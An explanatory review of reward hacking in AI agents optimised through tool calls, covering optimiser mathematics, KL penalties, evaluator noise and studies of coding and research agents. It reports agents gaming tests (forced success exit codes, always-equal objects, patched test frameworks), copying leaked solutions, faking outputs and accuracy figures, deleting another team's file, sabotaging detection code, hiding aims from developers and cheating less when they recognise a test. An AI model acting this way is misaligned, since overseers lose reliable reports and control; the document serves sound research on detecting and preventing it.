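# Reward hacking when AI agents are optimised through tool calls and discrete steps

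## How agents are optimised when gradients cannot pass through their tools

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation finds and reinforces behaviour that earns a high score without accomplishing the intended task. The problem is older than language models. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that circled for bonus points instead of finishing the course, and an evolved electronic circuit that picked up oscillations from nearby computers by radio instead of producing its own.

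AI agents are a newer setting for reward hacking. An agent is a language model that works through a task in discrete steps, some of which call tools such as a search engine, a command shell or a program that runs tests. Developers train an image classifier by computing how each weight affects the final error, but they cannot train an agent this way because the computation breaks off wherever the agent picks a word or calls a tool. Instead, they use methods that need only a score for each attempt. With most of these methods, the score is the only information about the task that reaches the optimiser, so it cannot distinguish an attempt that succeeded from one that got the same score through a scoring mistake.

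### One run, from question to score

In an invented example, a model is asked how many metres taller the Hoover Dam is than the Grand Coulee Dam. The model writes a search query followed by a stop marker. The software around the model detects the marker, pauses the model, sends the query and adds the retrieved passages to the model's context. The passages give heights of 221 and 168 metres, so the model writes a line of Python to subtract them, and a code interpreter returns 53. The model then writes its answer, and an evaluator, meaning whatever issues the score, checks it. In this example, the evaluator is a short program that returns 1 if the string "53" occurs anywhere in the answer and 0 otherwise.

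A rollout is the whole sequence from prompt to score. *VerlTool* (2025), which describes a framework for training tool-using models, writes a rollout as a chain a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, where each a is a stretch of text from the model and each o is an observation from a tool.

Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, uses the chain rule of calculus to multiply together the slopes of all the steps between a weight and the final score, so every step must have a slope. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) state in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that backpropagation is sufficient only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the weights.

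The dam rollout fails this condition as soon as the model picks a word. The probability the network computes for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) varies smoothly with its weights, but a sampler then draws one token. If a small change to a weight raises the probability of "Hoover" from 0.61 to 0.62, the sampler will almost always return the token it would have returned anyway, and occasionally a completely different one. Because the output either stays the same or jumps, it has no slope for training to follow.

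Gradients also cannot pass through the search engine. It maps a string to a list of documents, and no derivative describes how the list changes when one letter of the query changes. Even if the engine were a neural network, it would usually run on someone else's servers, where the training program cannot compute gradients through it. The evaluator also has no useful derivative, since it returns only 0 or 1.

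Continuous relaxations, such as the one in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016), let gradients pass through the choice of token by replacing the sampled token with a weighted blend of all tokens. But a search engine can't accept such a blend as a query.

### The score and the task

The string check in the dam example is a proxy reward, the score that optimisation actually uses. The intended reward is the quality the designers wanted that score to measure, in this case a correct difference in height. The two agree on most answers but differ on one that lists every whole number from 1 to 100, which contains "53" without identifying it as the difference. That list is an exploit, a behaviour that raises the proxy reward without doing the intended task. An optimiser hacks the reward when it finds exploits and makes them more frequent.

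Specification gaming is a wider term than reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This includes cases with no training algorithm, such as a student copying homework.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

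Skalse and colleagues turned the idea into a formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for an agent means the model itself, and J is the total reward a policy can expect. A proxy and a true reward are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, changing from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, never reverses a ranking in this way. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic does, because a robot that cleans only the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms. They prove that, over all possible stochastic policies, a proxy and a true reward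 can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, but that useful unhackable pairs always exist over a finite set of policies. Whether a given proxy does harm therefore depends partly on which policies an optimiser can reach.

Other definitions require more than a reversible ranking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and defines reward hacking as optimisation that breaks this correlation and leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. An agent that exploits its reward by listing numbers on a tenth of its tasks may still have a higher true reward than before training, if it has become much better at the rest. In that case, this definition would not count the exploit as reward hacking.

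### How each optimiser uses a score

Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean any search process that produces a sequence of candidates and tends towards higher proxy reward. Policy gradients, evolution and simple selection all fit that description, but they differ in what they change and in how many scores they use before each change.

**Policy gradients** change the model's weights. Write p(τ) for the probability that the current model produces rollout τ, and R(τ) for the score of that rollout. Then

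∇ E[R(τ)] = E[ R(τ) · ∇ log p(τ) ].

The expected score is the sum of p(τ)·R(τ) over all possible rollouts τ. Changing the weights changes p but not the score of a given rollout, so the gradient is the sum of R(τ)·∇p(τ). The identity ∇p = p · ∇ log p turns that sum back into an average over rollouts. To estimate it, the developer samples some rollouts, multiplies each one's score by the gradient of its log-probability, and averages the results. This method, called the score-function estimator or REINFORCE, uses the value of R but not its derivative.

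The tools also drop out of the formula. The logarithm of p(τ) is a sum, with one term for each stretch of text the model wrote and one for each tool response. Given the query, the search engine's response does not depend on the model's weights, so the gradient of its term is zero. Schulman and colleagues point out that the probabilities of such steps need not be known. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise masks retrieved text out of the loss in training, so that only tokens from the model contribute to the update. Training leaves the search engine unchanged while the agent adapts to it, including its quirks.

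Practitioners usually subtract a baseline, typically an average score, from R. This makes individual gradient estimates vary much less without changing the expected gradient.

**GRPO**, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, takes its baseline from other rollouts of the same prompt. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a way to avoid training a second large model to predict scores. For each prompt it samples a group of G rollouts with scores r₁ to r_G and gives rollout i the advantage

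Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Every token the model wrote in rollout i receives the weight Aᵢ, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update. Suppose eight rollouts attempt the dam question, seven fail, and one passes by listing the numbers from 1 to 100. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the list gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest failure gets −0.38. If four of the eight had passed, each pass would have received only +1. If all eight had failed or all had passed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

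**Evolution strategies (ES)** also change the weights, but put the randomness there instead of in the choice of tokens. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, make N copies of the model, add random noise εₙ scaled by σ to each copy's weights, score each copy, and update

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Rₙ εₙ,

where α is the step size and Rₙ the standardised score of copy n. Noise that went with high scores enters the weights with a positive sign, and noise that went with low scores is reversed. Each copy answers deterministically, always taking its most probable token, so that differences in score come from the weights alone. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies, where earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. They also argue that scoring a cloud of perturbed models makes a reward harder to hack.

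**Best-of-n** leaves the model alone. It samples n outputs and returns the one with the highest score:

y* = the yᵢ that maximises R(yᵢ), for i = 1, …, n.

Selection affects later tasks only if the developer trains the model on the selected outputs. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, as Shao and colleagues describe it, the developer samples outputs, discards those the checker rejects, and trains the model to imitate the rest. They place this method in the same family as GRPO, since both multiply the log-probability gradient of each output by a coefficient. In rejection sampling fine-tuning the coefficient is 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones, whereas in GRPO it varies with the score and can be negative. Rejection sampling fine-tuning therefore gives an exploit that passes the checker the same weight as a correct answer.

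**Program evolution** changes a program, usually while the language model's weights stay fixed. The loop keeps a pool of scored programs, picks some of the best as parents, prompts a language model to write an edited version, runs the evaluator on the result and adds it to the pool. Code accumulates in the pool, so a trick that enters early can be passed down to later programs and refined.

**Prompt rewriting** changes the agent's instructions. An optimiser runs the agent on a batch of tasks with the current prompt, proposes a new prompt, runs the agent again and keeps the prompt with the higher average score. Often a language model writes the new prompt after reading transcripts of failed runs. These transcripts give the optimiser more information than the score alone, and may reveal how the evaluator works.

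| Optimiser | What changes | Scores behind one change |
|---|---|---|
| Score-function policy gradient | Model weights | One per rollout in the batch |
| GRPO | Model weights | G per prompt; 64 in Shao and colleagues |
| Evolution strategies | Model weights | One per perturbed model; 30 in Qiu and colleagues |
| Best-of-n | The output returned | n |
| Training on selected outputs | Model weights | One per sampled output, including the discarded ones |
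| Program evolution | A program | One evaluation for each new program |
| Prompt rewriting | The instructions | One per task, for each candidate prompt |

### The KL penalty

Developers who train weights often add a term that holds the model near its starting point. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model before training:

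KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ],

averaged over outputs y that the trained model produces for prompt x. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour text that the reference model would rarely have written. The penalised objective is E[R] − β · KL, with β setting the price of moving away. Shao and colleagues used β = 0.04.

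The KL penalty can be weak. Suppose the reference model lists numbers in one answer out of 1,000, and training makes the model do so in every answer. This change requires a KL divergence of at least log(1,000), about 6.9. At β = 0.04, the penalty for that divergence is about 0.28, while the exploit raises the score from near 0 to 1 on every question the model could not otherwise answer. GRPO averages the penalty over the tokens of an output, which reduces it further.

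A larger β would penalise reward hacking more, but it would penalise honest improvement at the same rate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty limits the damage a proxy can do by limiting how far the model may move, but does not fix the proxy itself. The same paper notes that some recent large training runs omit the penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a language-model judge with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting.

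### Variance, bias, noise and systematic error

Discussions of training error often run together two faults of the optimiser and two faults of the evaluator.

*Variance of the update estimate* is how much the update would differ if the developer drew a fresh batch of rollouts from the same model. Using more rollouts reduces it. Score-function estimates have high variance, and Schulman and colleagues note that it often grows linearly with the dimension of whatever is being sampled. In GRPO, according to *OR Else* (2026), the variance depends on the group size and the diversity of the rewards.

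*Bias of the update estimate* is the gap between the true gradient of the expected score and the average of the estimates over infinitely many batches. More rollouts do not close it. The plain score-function estimator is unbiased. GRPO introduces some bias when it divides by the standard deviation, as the jump from +1 to +2.65 in the dam example suggests, because this gives too much weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts get the same score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this effect and adds that removing the division has a drawback, since it gives less weight to questions on which the model has only just begun to succeed. A separate bias in GRPO can favour longer responses.

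"Unbiased" here means that the estimate matches the gradient of the proxy reward on average. The string check wrongly rewards lists of numbers, so an unbiased estimate of its gradient reflects that flaw too.

*Random noise in the evaluator* is error that has nothing to do with what the response contains beyond whether it is right or wrong. A test machine that times out at random is an example. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, set out the arithmetic. Let ρ⁺ be the rate at which the evaluator accepts wrong responses and ρ⁻ the rate at which it rejects right ones. With r* for the intended reward (0 or 1), the average score is

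ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r*.

The baseline removes the constant ρ⁺, leaving the true signal scaled by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. An evaluator that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has J = 0.7, so the signal is weaker but still points in the right direction. Models can tolerate a surprising amount of this noise. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were inverted. With clean rewards it reached 75.85%. Tolerance varies by model, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

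*Systematic error in the evaluator* depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. For example, the string check makes the same error on every list of numbers, and a model can learn to produce lists, unlike random timeouts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes such an error in a set of software tests as a standing reward for one specific wrong program.

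*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) best demonstrates the difference, using arithmetic tasks in which the experimenters chose the evaluator's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the evaluator wrongly accepted responses containing "python". When it wrongly accepted responses opening with "Certainly", accuracy plateaued at 64.3%. The model did not adopt the trigger when it worked only half the time. Neither an overall error rate nor J would have predicted these outcomes, because neither measures whether a model can cause the error deliberately.

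### Exact optimisation of a faulty score

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a mathematical model without estimation error to test whether reward hacking comes from crude optimisation and could be cured by better gradient estimates. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the score. In the model, the weights follow the exact gradient of the expected score in continuous time. The evaluator is fixed and accepts every correct response, but it also accepts some wrong ones.

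Let p be the share of responses the evaluator accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Correctness is then p(1 − q). Under exact gradient ascent p can never fall, but nothing in the objective refers to q. Correctness declines at any moment when

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards exploits, and the right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises. Moya and colleagues trace growth in q to two sources. They call the first leakage. The change in weights that favours correct responses over rejected ones may also favour exploits over correct responses. In the dam example, a model that learns to state numbers instead of declining to answer will produce more right answers and also more lists. Leakage can also be negative, which protects against hacking. The second source,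 which they call hack bias, is never negative. Exploits contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training increases that share more strongly as it grows.

They also prove that no monitor can detect the problem from the training record alone, because the prompts, responses, scores and gradients would be the same whether the accepted responses were right or wrong. A KL penalty has the same limit because it also uses only the model and the evaluator.

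How bad the result of optimisation is depends on how the exploit's score compares with that of honest work. In CoastRunners, circling scored higher than racing, so a perfect optimiser of the game score would leave the course. With a pass-or-fail evaluator, an exploit can at best tie with a correct answer, and an optimiser may settle on either. But exploits have an advantage across a whole set of tasks, because an exploit such as answering with a list of numbers works on hard questions as well as easy ones. A model therefore gets the highest average score by using the exploit at least wherever honest work fails.

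Variance and bias in the update can therefore affect which exploits a run finds and how soon, and a short or unlucky run may find none. But the exploits would still be rewarded if the update had neither variance nor bias. Krakovna and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their collection of cases. They attribute the fault to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, and note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unwanted solution that a poorer one would miss.

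### Search breadth

Search breadth is the number and variety of candidates an optimiser scores before it commits to a change. Its effect on discovery is easy to calculate in the simplest case. If each sample contains a given exploit with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n samples contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An exploit with a probability of 0.001 per sample appears in about 0.8% of batches of 8 samples, 6% of batches of 64, and 63% of batches of 1,000. Small batches are only briefly safer in a long training run. After 400 batches of 8, the chance that the exploit has appeared at least once is 96%, provided its probability has not changed.

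In policy-gradient training, the first appearance of an exploit can raise p, the probability that a rollout uses it. If only one rollout in a group of eight passes, it gets a large advantage of +2.65, which makes similar rollouts more likely. If p rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the chance of seeing the exploit in the next batch of 8 goes from 0.8% to 7.7%. Best-of-n leaves p unchanged, but it will select an exploit that appears only once if the exploit outscores the honest candidates or wins the tie.

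The formula also assumes that samples are independent, but in real searches they often aren't. A thousand near-identical outputs explore less than a thousand varied ones. In program evolution, dependence can instead make an exploit easier to find, because each new program descends from earlier high scorers, and the search can build in stages an exploit that a single sample would almost never contain. For ES, p would have to be the chance that a random change to the weights produces a model with the exploit, which can differ greatly from the chance that the unperturbed model samples it.

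A model may also find an exploit without adopting it. In the arithmetic experiments with planted evaluator errors, the loss of accuracy tracked how often the model initially produced the trigger, multiplied by how much better a response scored when it contained the trigger. The discovery formula includes only the frequency. An exploit that appears constantly but barely raises the score may never spread. Sampling from the starting model will never produce an exploit that has zero probability under that model, even if the exploit would raise the score on every task.

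## Policy-gradient training of coding agents against software tests

A coding agent works inside a copy of a software project, where it reads files, runs commands, edits code and submits the result. Its reward depends on a test suite that checks how the submitted program behaves, but not how the agent produced it. Agents can often reach files that contain the answer or control the tests, so they can also increase their reward without programming better.

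### Copied solutions in Maco-RL

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on a mixture of bug repair, terminal work, office tasks and adding features to existing software. The feature tasks came from the CodeWorld environment. For each task, the agent receives a requirements document and changes several files. It earns a reward only if its code passes every test, including tests that the old features still work.

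Zhang and colleagues used RLOO, a policy-gradient method close to GRPO, and switched off the KL penalty. RLOO samples eight rollouts per task and subtracts the average reward of the other seven from each rollout's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If only one of the eight rollouts passes, it gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −0.14.

During training, the models found copies of the code they were supposed to write. In bug-repair tasks, they looked up the real fix in the project's version history. In CodeWorld, they recovered finished code from build directories, package archives and installation caches. Zhang and colleagues found this behaviour in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts in one early run, and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. These figures imply that a rollout with copied code was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one without.

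Honest solutions rarely earned a reward in CodeWorld. Before training, Zhang and colleagues screened the tasks with another Qwen model, which failed all eight attempts on about 83% of them. A copied solution could therefore easily be the only pass in its group and receive the full advantage of +1.

Maco-RL's task sampling can add to this effect. The sampler normally reserves 60% of its samples for tasks with at least one pass, and gives most weight to those the model passes about twice in eight attempts. A pass with copied code counts like any other, so it moves a task out of the unsolved pool and can bring that task more rollouts.

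Zhang and colleagues responded by removing the revealing version history, build files, installed copies and duplicate source directories. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring so that an agent's edits could not affect the result. They do not report a hacking rate for training after these repairs, so the size of the effect is unknown. They had found the leaks in early experiments. The main run on the stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, still raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, from 70.2% to 79.0%, which suggests that the model could improve without the copies.

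Separately, the language-model judge that helped to grade the office tasks was too lenient about malformed tool calls. At step 93, one rollout received full reward even though the software had rejected 90 of its calls over 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office-task rollouts used for training contained rejected calls, and the reward collapsed soon after.

Zhang and colleagues needed three attempts to repair this. They first restarted from step 70 and deducted 0.1 for each malformed call, but performance degraded again at step 146. They then restarted from step 130 with shorter limits on each rollout, and the reward collapsed at step 187. Finally, they restarted from step 170 and ended any rollout at its first malformed call, giving it zero reward. Training then stayed stable through step 270.

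### Hacking in Anthropic's production environments

The Maco-RL models found the leaked code on their own. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) instead gave a pretrained model knowledge of exploits. In one version of the experiment, the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained it further on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks. In the other, they described the exploits in the prompt. They then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments they knew to be vulnerable, chosen from those Anthropic had used to train its real models.

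The study centred on three types of exploit. One ended the test program early with a status code that signals success. Another submitted an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. The third altered the test framework so that it reported failures as passes. Like the list of numbers in the dam example, all three target the tests and not the task, so they work on many different problems.

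When the model learned to use the exploits, its scores on tests of other bad behaviour also rose sharply. It showed two behaviours that the training had not rewarded. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning described hiding its real aims from its developers. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

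When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked but misbehaved much less elsewhere. The exploits and rewards were the same, so the optimiser and evaluator alone cannot explain what generalised.

The study shows how training strengthens an exploit that the model already knows. It provides little evidence about how easily policy gradients discover exploits, because the researchers supplied them. In the discovery formula, the documents and prompts raised p, the chance that a rollout contains the exploit, before the first update.

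In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Both models reliably learned to hack, and they also hacked in unseen environments with a different structure. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. However, neither model developed the severe misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported. The evidence that hacking spreads from one coding task to another is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it leads to sabotage.

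### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

The training studies measure exploits while the optimiser is rewarding them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) instead tested 13 finished models, with fixed weights, on tasks that offer both an honest route and a shortcut. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and all have since been superseded.

Each model could use a command shell, a Python interpreter and a file system, but not the internet, and had 15 minutes per task. The prompt included an instruction to complete the task and did not mention cheating or evaluation. The tasks fall into four families: processing data, searching logs for the cause of a fault, making a program faster, and reconstructing a dataset from damaged or scattered files. Each family has six steps, which the model attempts separately or in chains where later steps need the output of earlier ones.

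A grader outside the model's workspace recomputed the correct answers. Separately, a set of fixed rules searched the log of commands and file changes for six kinds of exploit:

- **Leakage:** the agent takes answers from nearby files that are not part of the task.
- **Tampering:** the agent changes the code or settings that measure its work.
- **Sequence manipulation:** the agent skips required steps, for example by inventing the files they should have produced.
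- **Proxy gaming:** the agent exploits weaknesses in how the grader reads results, such as a check that looks only for the right fields.
- **Special-casing:** the agent writes code that handles the visible test cases but not the general problem.
- **Denial of evaluation:** the agent tries to crash or stall the grader.

Sequence manipulation was the most common type of exploit, at 31% of the total. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the program that checks submissions, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with made-up accuracy figures. In another run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log, but it found a file containing the answers and copied them.

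The second case is less clear-cut than the first because the instructions did not forbid reading the file and the output was correct. Thaman scores correctness and exploits separately, so this run counted as both a success and a hack. In a manual check of 50 runs that the rules had flagged, three flags were mistaken. All three were borderline leakage cases in which the agent listed a directory but did not use what it found.

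The hard version of each step has more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, which increase the work needed to solve it honestly but leave the available shortcuts unchanged. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including the two that never hacked on the standard version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives rates for six of the models that Thaman tested.

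| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Longer chains also produced more hacking. Rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, and jumped at five, where the average was 8.1%. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. Agents can verify their own work only on the earlier steps. But the design changes length and hidden grading together, so it cannot separate their effects. It also uses only five chains of each length per model, so a single chain moves a model's rate by 20 percentage points. The 8.1% average across 13 models amounts to about five chains out of 65.

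Thaman then ran the tasks in a hardened environment with four defences. The agent could reach only the files it needed, intermediate outputs varied randomly between task instances, the grader verified each step, and stricter boundaries protected the grading code. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of observations, a relative fall of 87.7%, while task success hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Stricter boundaries alone cut the exploit rate to 3.8%, the largest effect of any single defence. The 6.5% baseline is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 published model rates on standard tasks, so the hardening experiment may have weighted models or tasks differently.

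The hardening experiment provides good causal evidence because it used the same models in both conditions. Part of the fall in exploits was guaranteed, since an agent cannot copy an answer file that has been removed. But agents could have switched to other exploits and mostly did not.

### What the DeepSeek comparison can support

Thaman's main evidence about reinforcement learning is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a hacking rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, and R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four task families. Thaman notes that the comparison is observational and describes the result as an association between hacking and post-training dominated by reinforcement learning.

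The models differ in all their training after pretraining. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, whereas V3 first learned from a large set of example responses. R1-Zero may hack more because of its reinforcement learning or because it never trained on supervised examples. They also trained on different tasks with different rewards.

The comparison provides even less evidence about the gradient estimator. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (2024) describes reinforcement learning with GRPO, which DeepSeek also used for R1-Zero, so the choice of estimator cannot explain the gap. Differences in the amount of reinforcement learning, the tasks, the rewards or the rest of the training might explain it.

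Sample size is less of a problem for the overall gap than for the details. Each model attempted 40 task instances separately and 35 chains, and Thaman counts every separately attempted step as an observation. The published confidence intervals (0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero) are consistent with about 275 observations per model, with roughly 2 exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the intervals may be too narrow if steps from the same instance resemble one another.

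The rates within each task family are harder to interpret. V3's rate for data processing is 0.4%, but one exploit among the 60 separately attempted steps in a family would give a rate of 1.7%. The family rates therefore cannot be simple shares of those steps, and the agreement across four families adds less support than it seems to.

Thaman also compares models from the same company. OpenAI's hacking rates rise from 0.9% for GPT-4o to between 6.8% and 11.8% for four reasoning models, whose training relied more heavily on reinforcement learning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hacked more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This pattern makes it less likely that the DeepSeek result was an accident of that company's training. However, Thaman says the low-scoring models were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, so it does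 not always produce a high hacking rate. The models also differ in capability, age and safety training.

Task difficulty had a large effect even when the model's weights were unchanged. V3's rate rose from 0.6% on standard tasks to 3.9% on hard ones. R1-Zero's rate was 23 times V3's on the standard tasks but less than six times V3's on the hard ones.

### Models that were slow to hack

Policy-gradient training does not always produce reward hacking, even when the tests contain loopholes. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a deliberate attempt to produce it. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had a checker that accepted the exploit, and a secure checker provided a comparison. The problem descriptions contained hints that could in principle let a model work out the loophole.

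The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the training settings, the mix of exploits and whether the model received feedback and a second attempt. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt explicitly asked for exploits.

In one training run, the reward rose about five times as fast as the gap between the vulnerable and secure checkers, so most of the early gain came from code that both checkers accepted. Many of the apparent hacks were honest but faulty attempts that the weaker checker had failed to reject, so deliberate hacking grew even more slowly than the gap did.

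EleutherAI then tested whether the model family mattered by training several models directly on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and testing them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suggests that Qwen's lower tendency to hack unprompted may explain why it learned to hack so slowly under reinforcement learning.

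Qwen 3's low tendency to hack fits the argument that policy gradients can reinforce only what the model samples. Yudelson and Ivanov's success with GPT-OSS 120b also fits, because that model starts with a greater tendency to hack.

But newer and larger Qwen models did copy code in Maco-RL, where they worked as agents inside real software projects. Programmers naturally look for existing implementations on disk, and finding one takes much less ingenuity than deducing a flaw in a checker from hints. Honest solutions were also rare in CodeWorld, which gave copying more of an advantage. The difference between the two results could come from the model, the exploit or the task, and neither experiment varied one of these while holding the others fixed during reinforcement learning.

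### Hacking rates in the newest models

The most recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) says that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 figures below come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on the same test, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

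| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's rates cover more than cheating on tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The agent met its stated goal by crossing a boundary, but it did not fool a test suite, so these rates are not directly comparable with those from Thaman's benchmark.

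Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, but their rates are higher and further apart on another benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports preliminary results from this unfinished benchmark, in which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate dropped from 34% to 7% when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark, while the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A low rate may therefore partly reflect a model's recognition that it is being tested.

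Human reviewers and language-model judges can both miss exploits or flag honest work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting known loopholes in terminal tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

A model with a near-zero cheating rate on one test may still cheat on others. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. None of these tests compared versions of a model trained with different optimisers, so they cannot show how much of the cheating comes from policy-gradient training.

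Hacking can also increase without any change to an agent's weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Under instructions that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

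## Policy-gradient training of research agents with fixed search tools

A research agent answers questions by searching the web or a document collection, reading the results and searching again. It can ignore everything it retrieves and still answer correctly, because the model may have already learned the answer in pretraining, whereas a coding agent that ignores its tools' output usually produces a program that fails.

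### The usual reward for a search agent

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, write the usual reward for these agents as

R = λ · R_format + (1 − λ) · R_answer.

R_format checks whether the rollout follows the required layout, including well-formed tool calls. R_answer scores the final answer, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms. A correctly written search request therefore counts towards the reward whatever the search returns. Neither term depends on whether the agent used the returned text.

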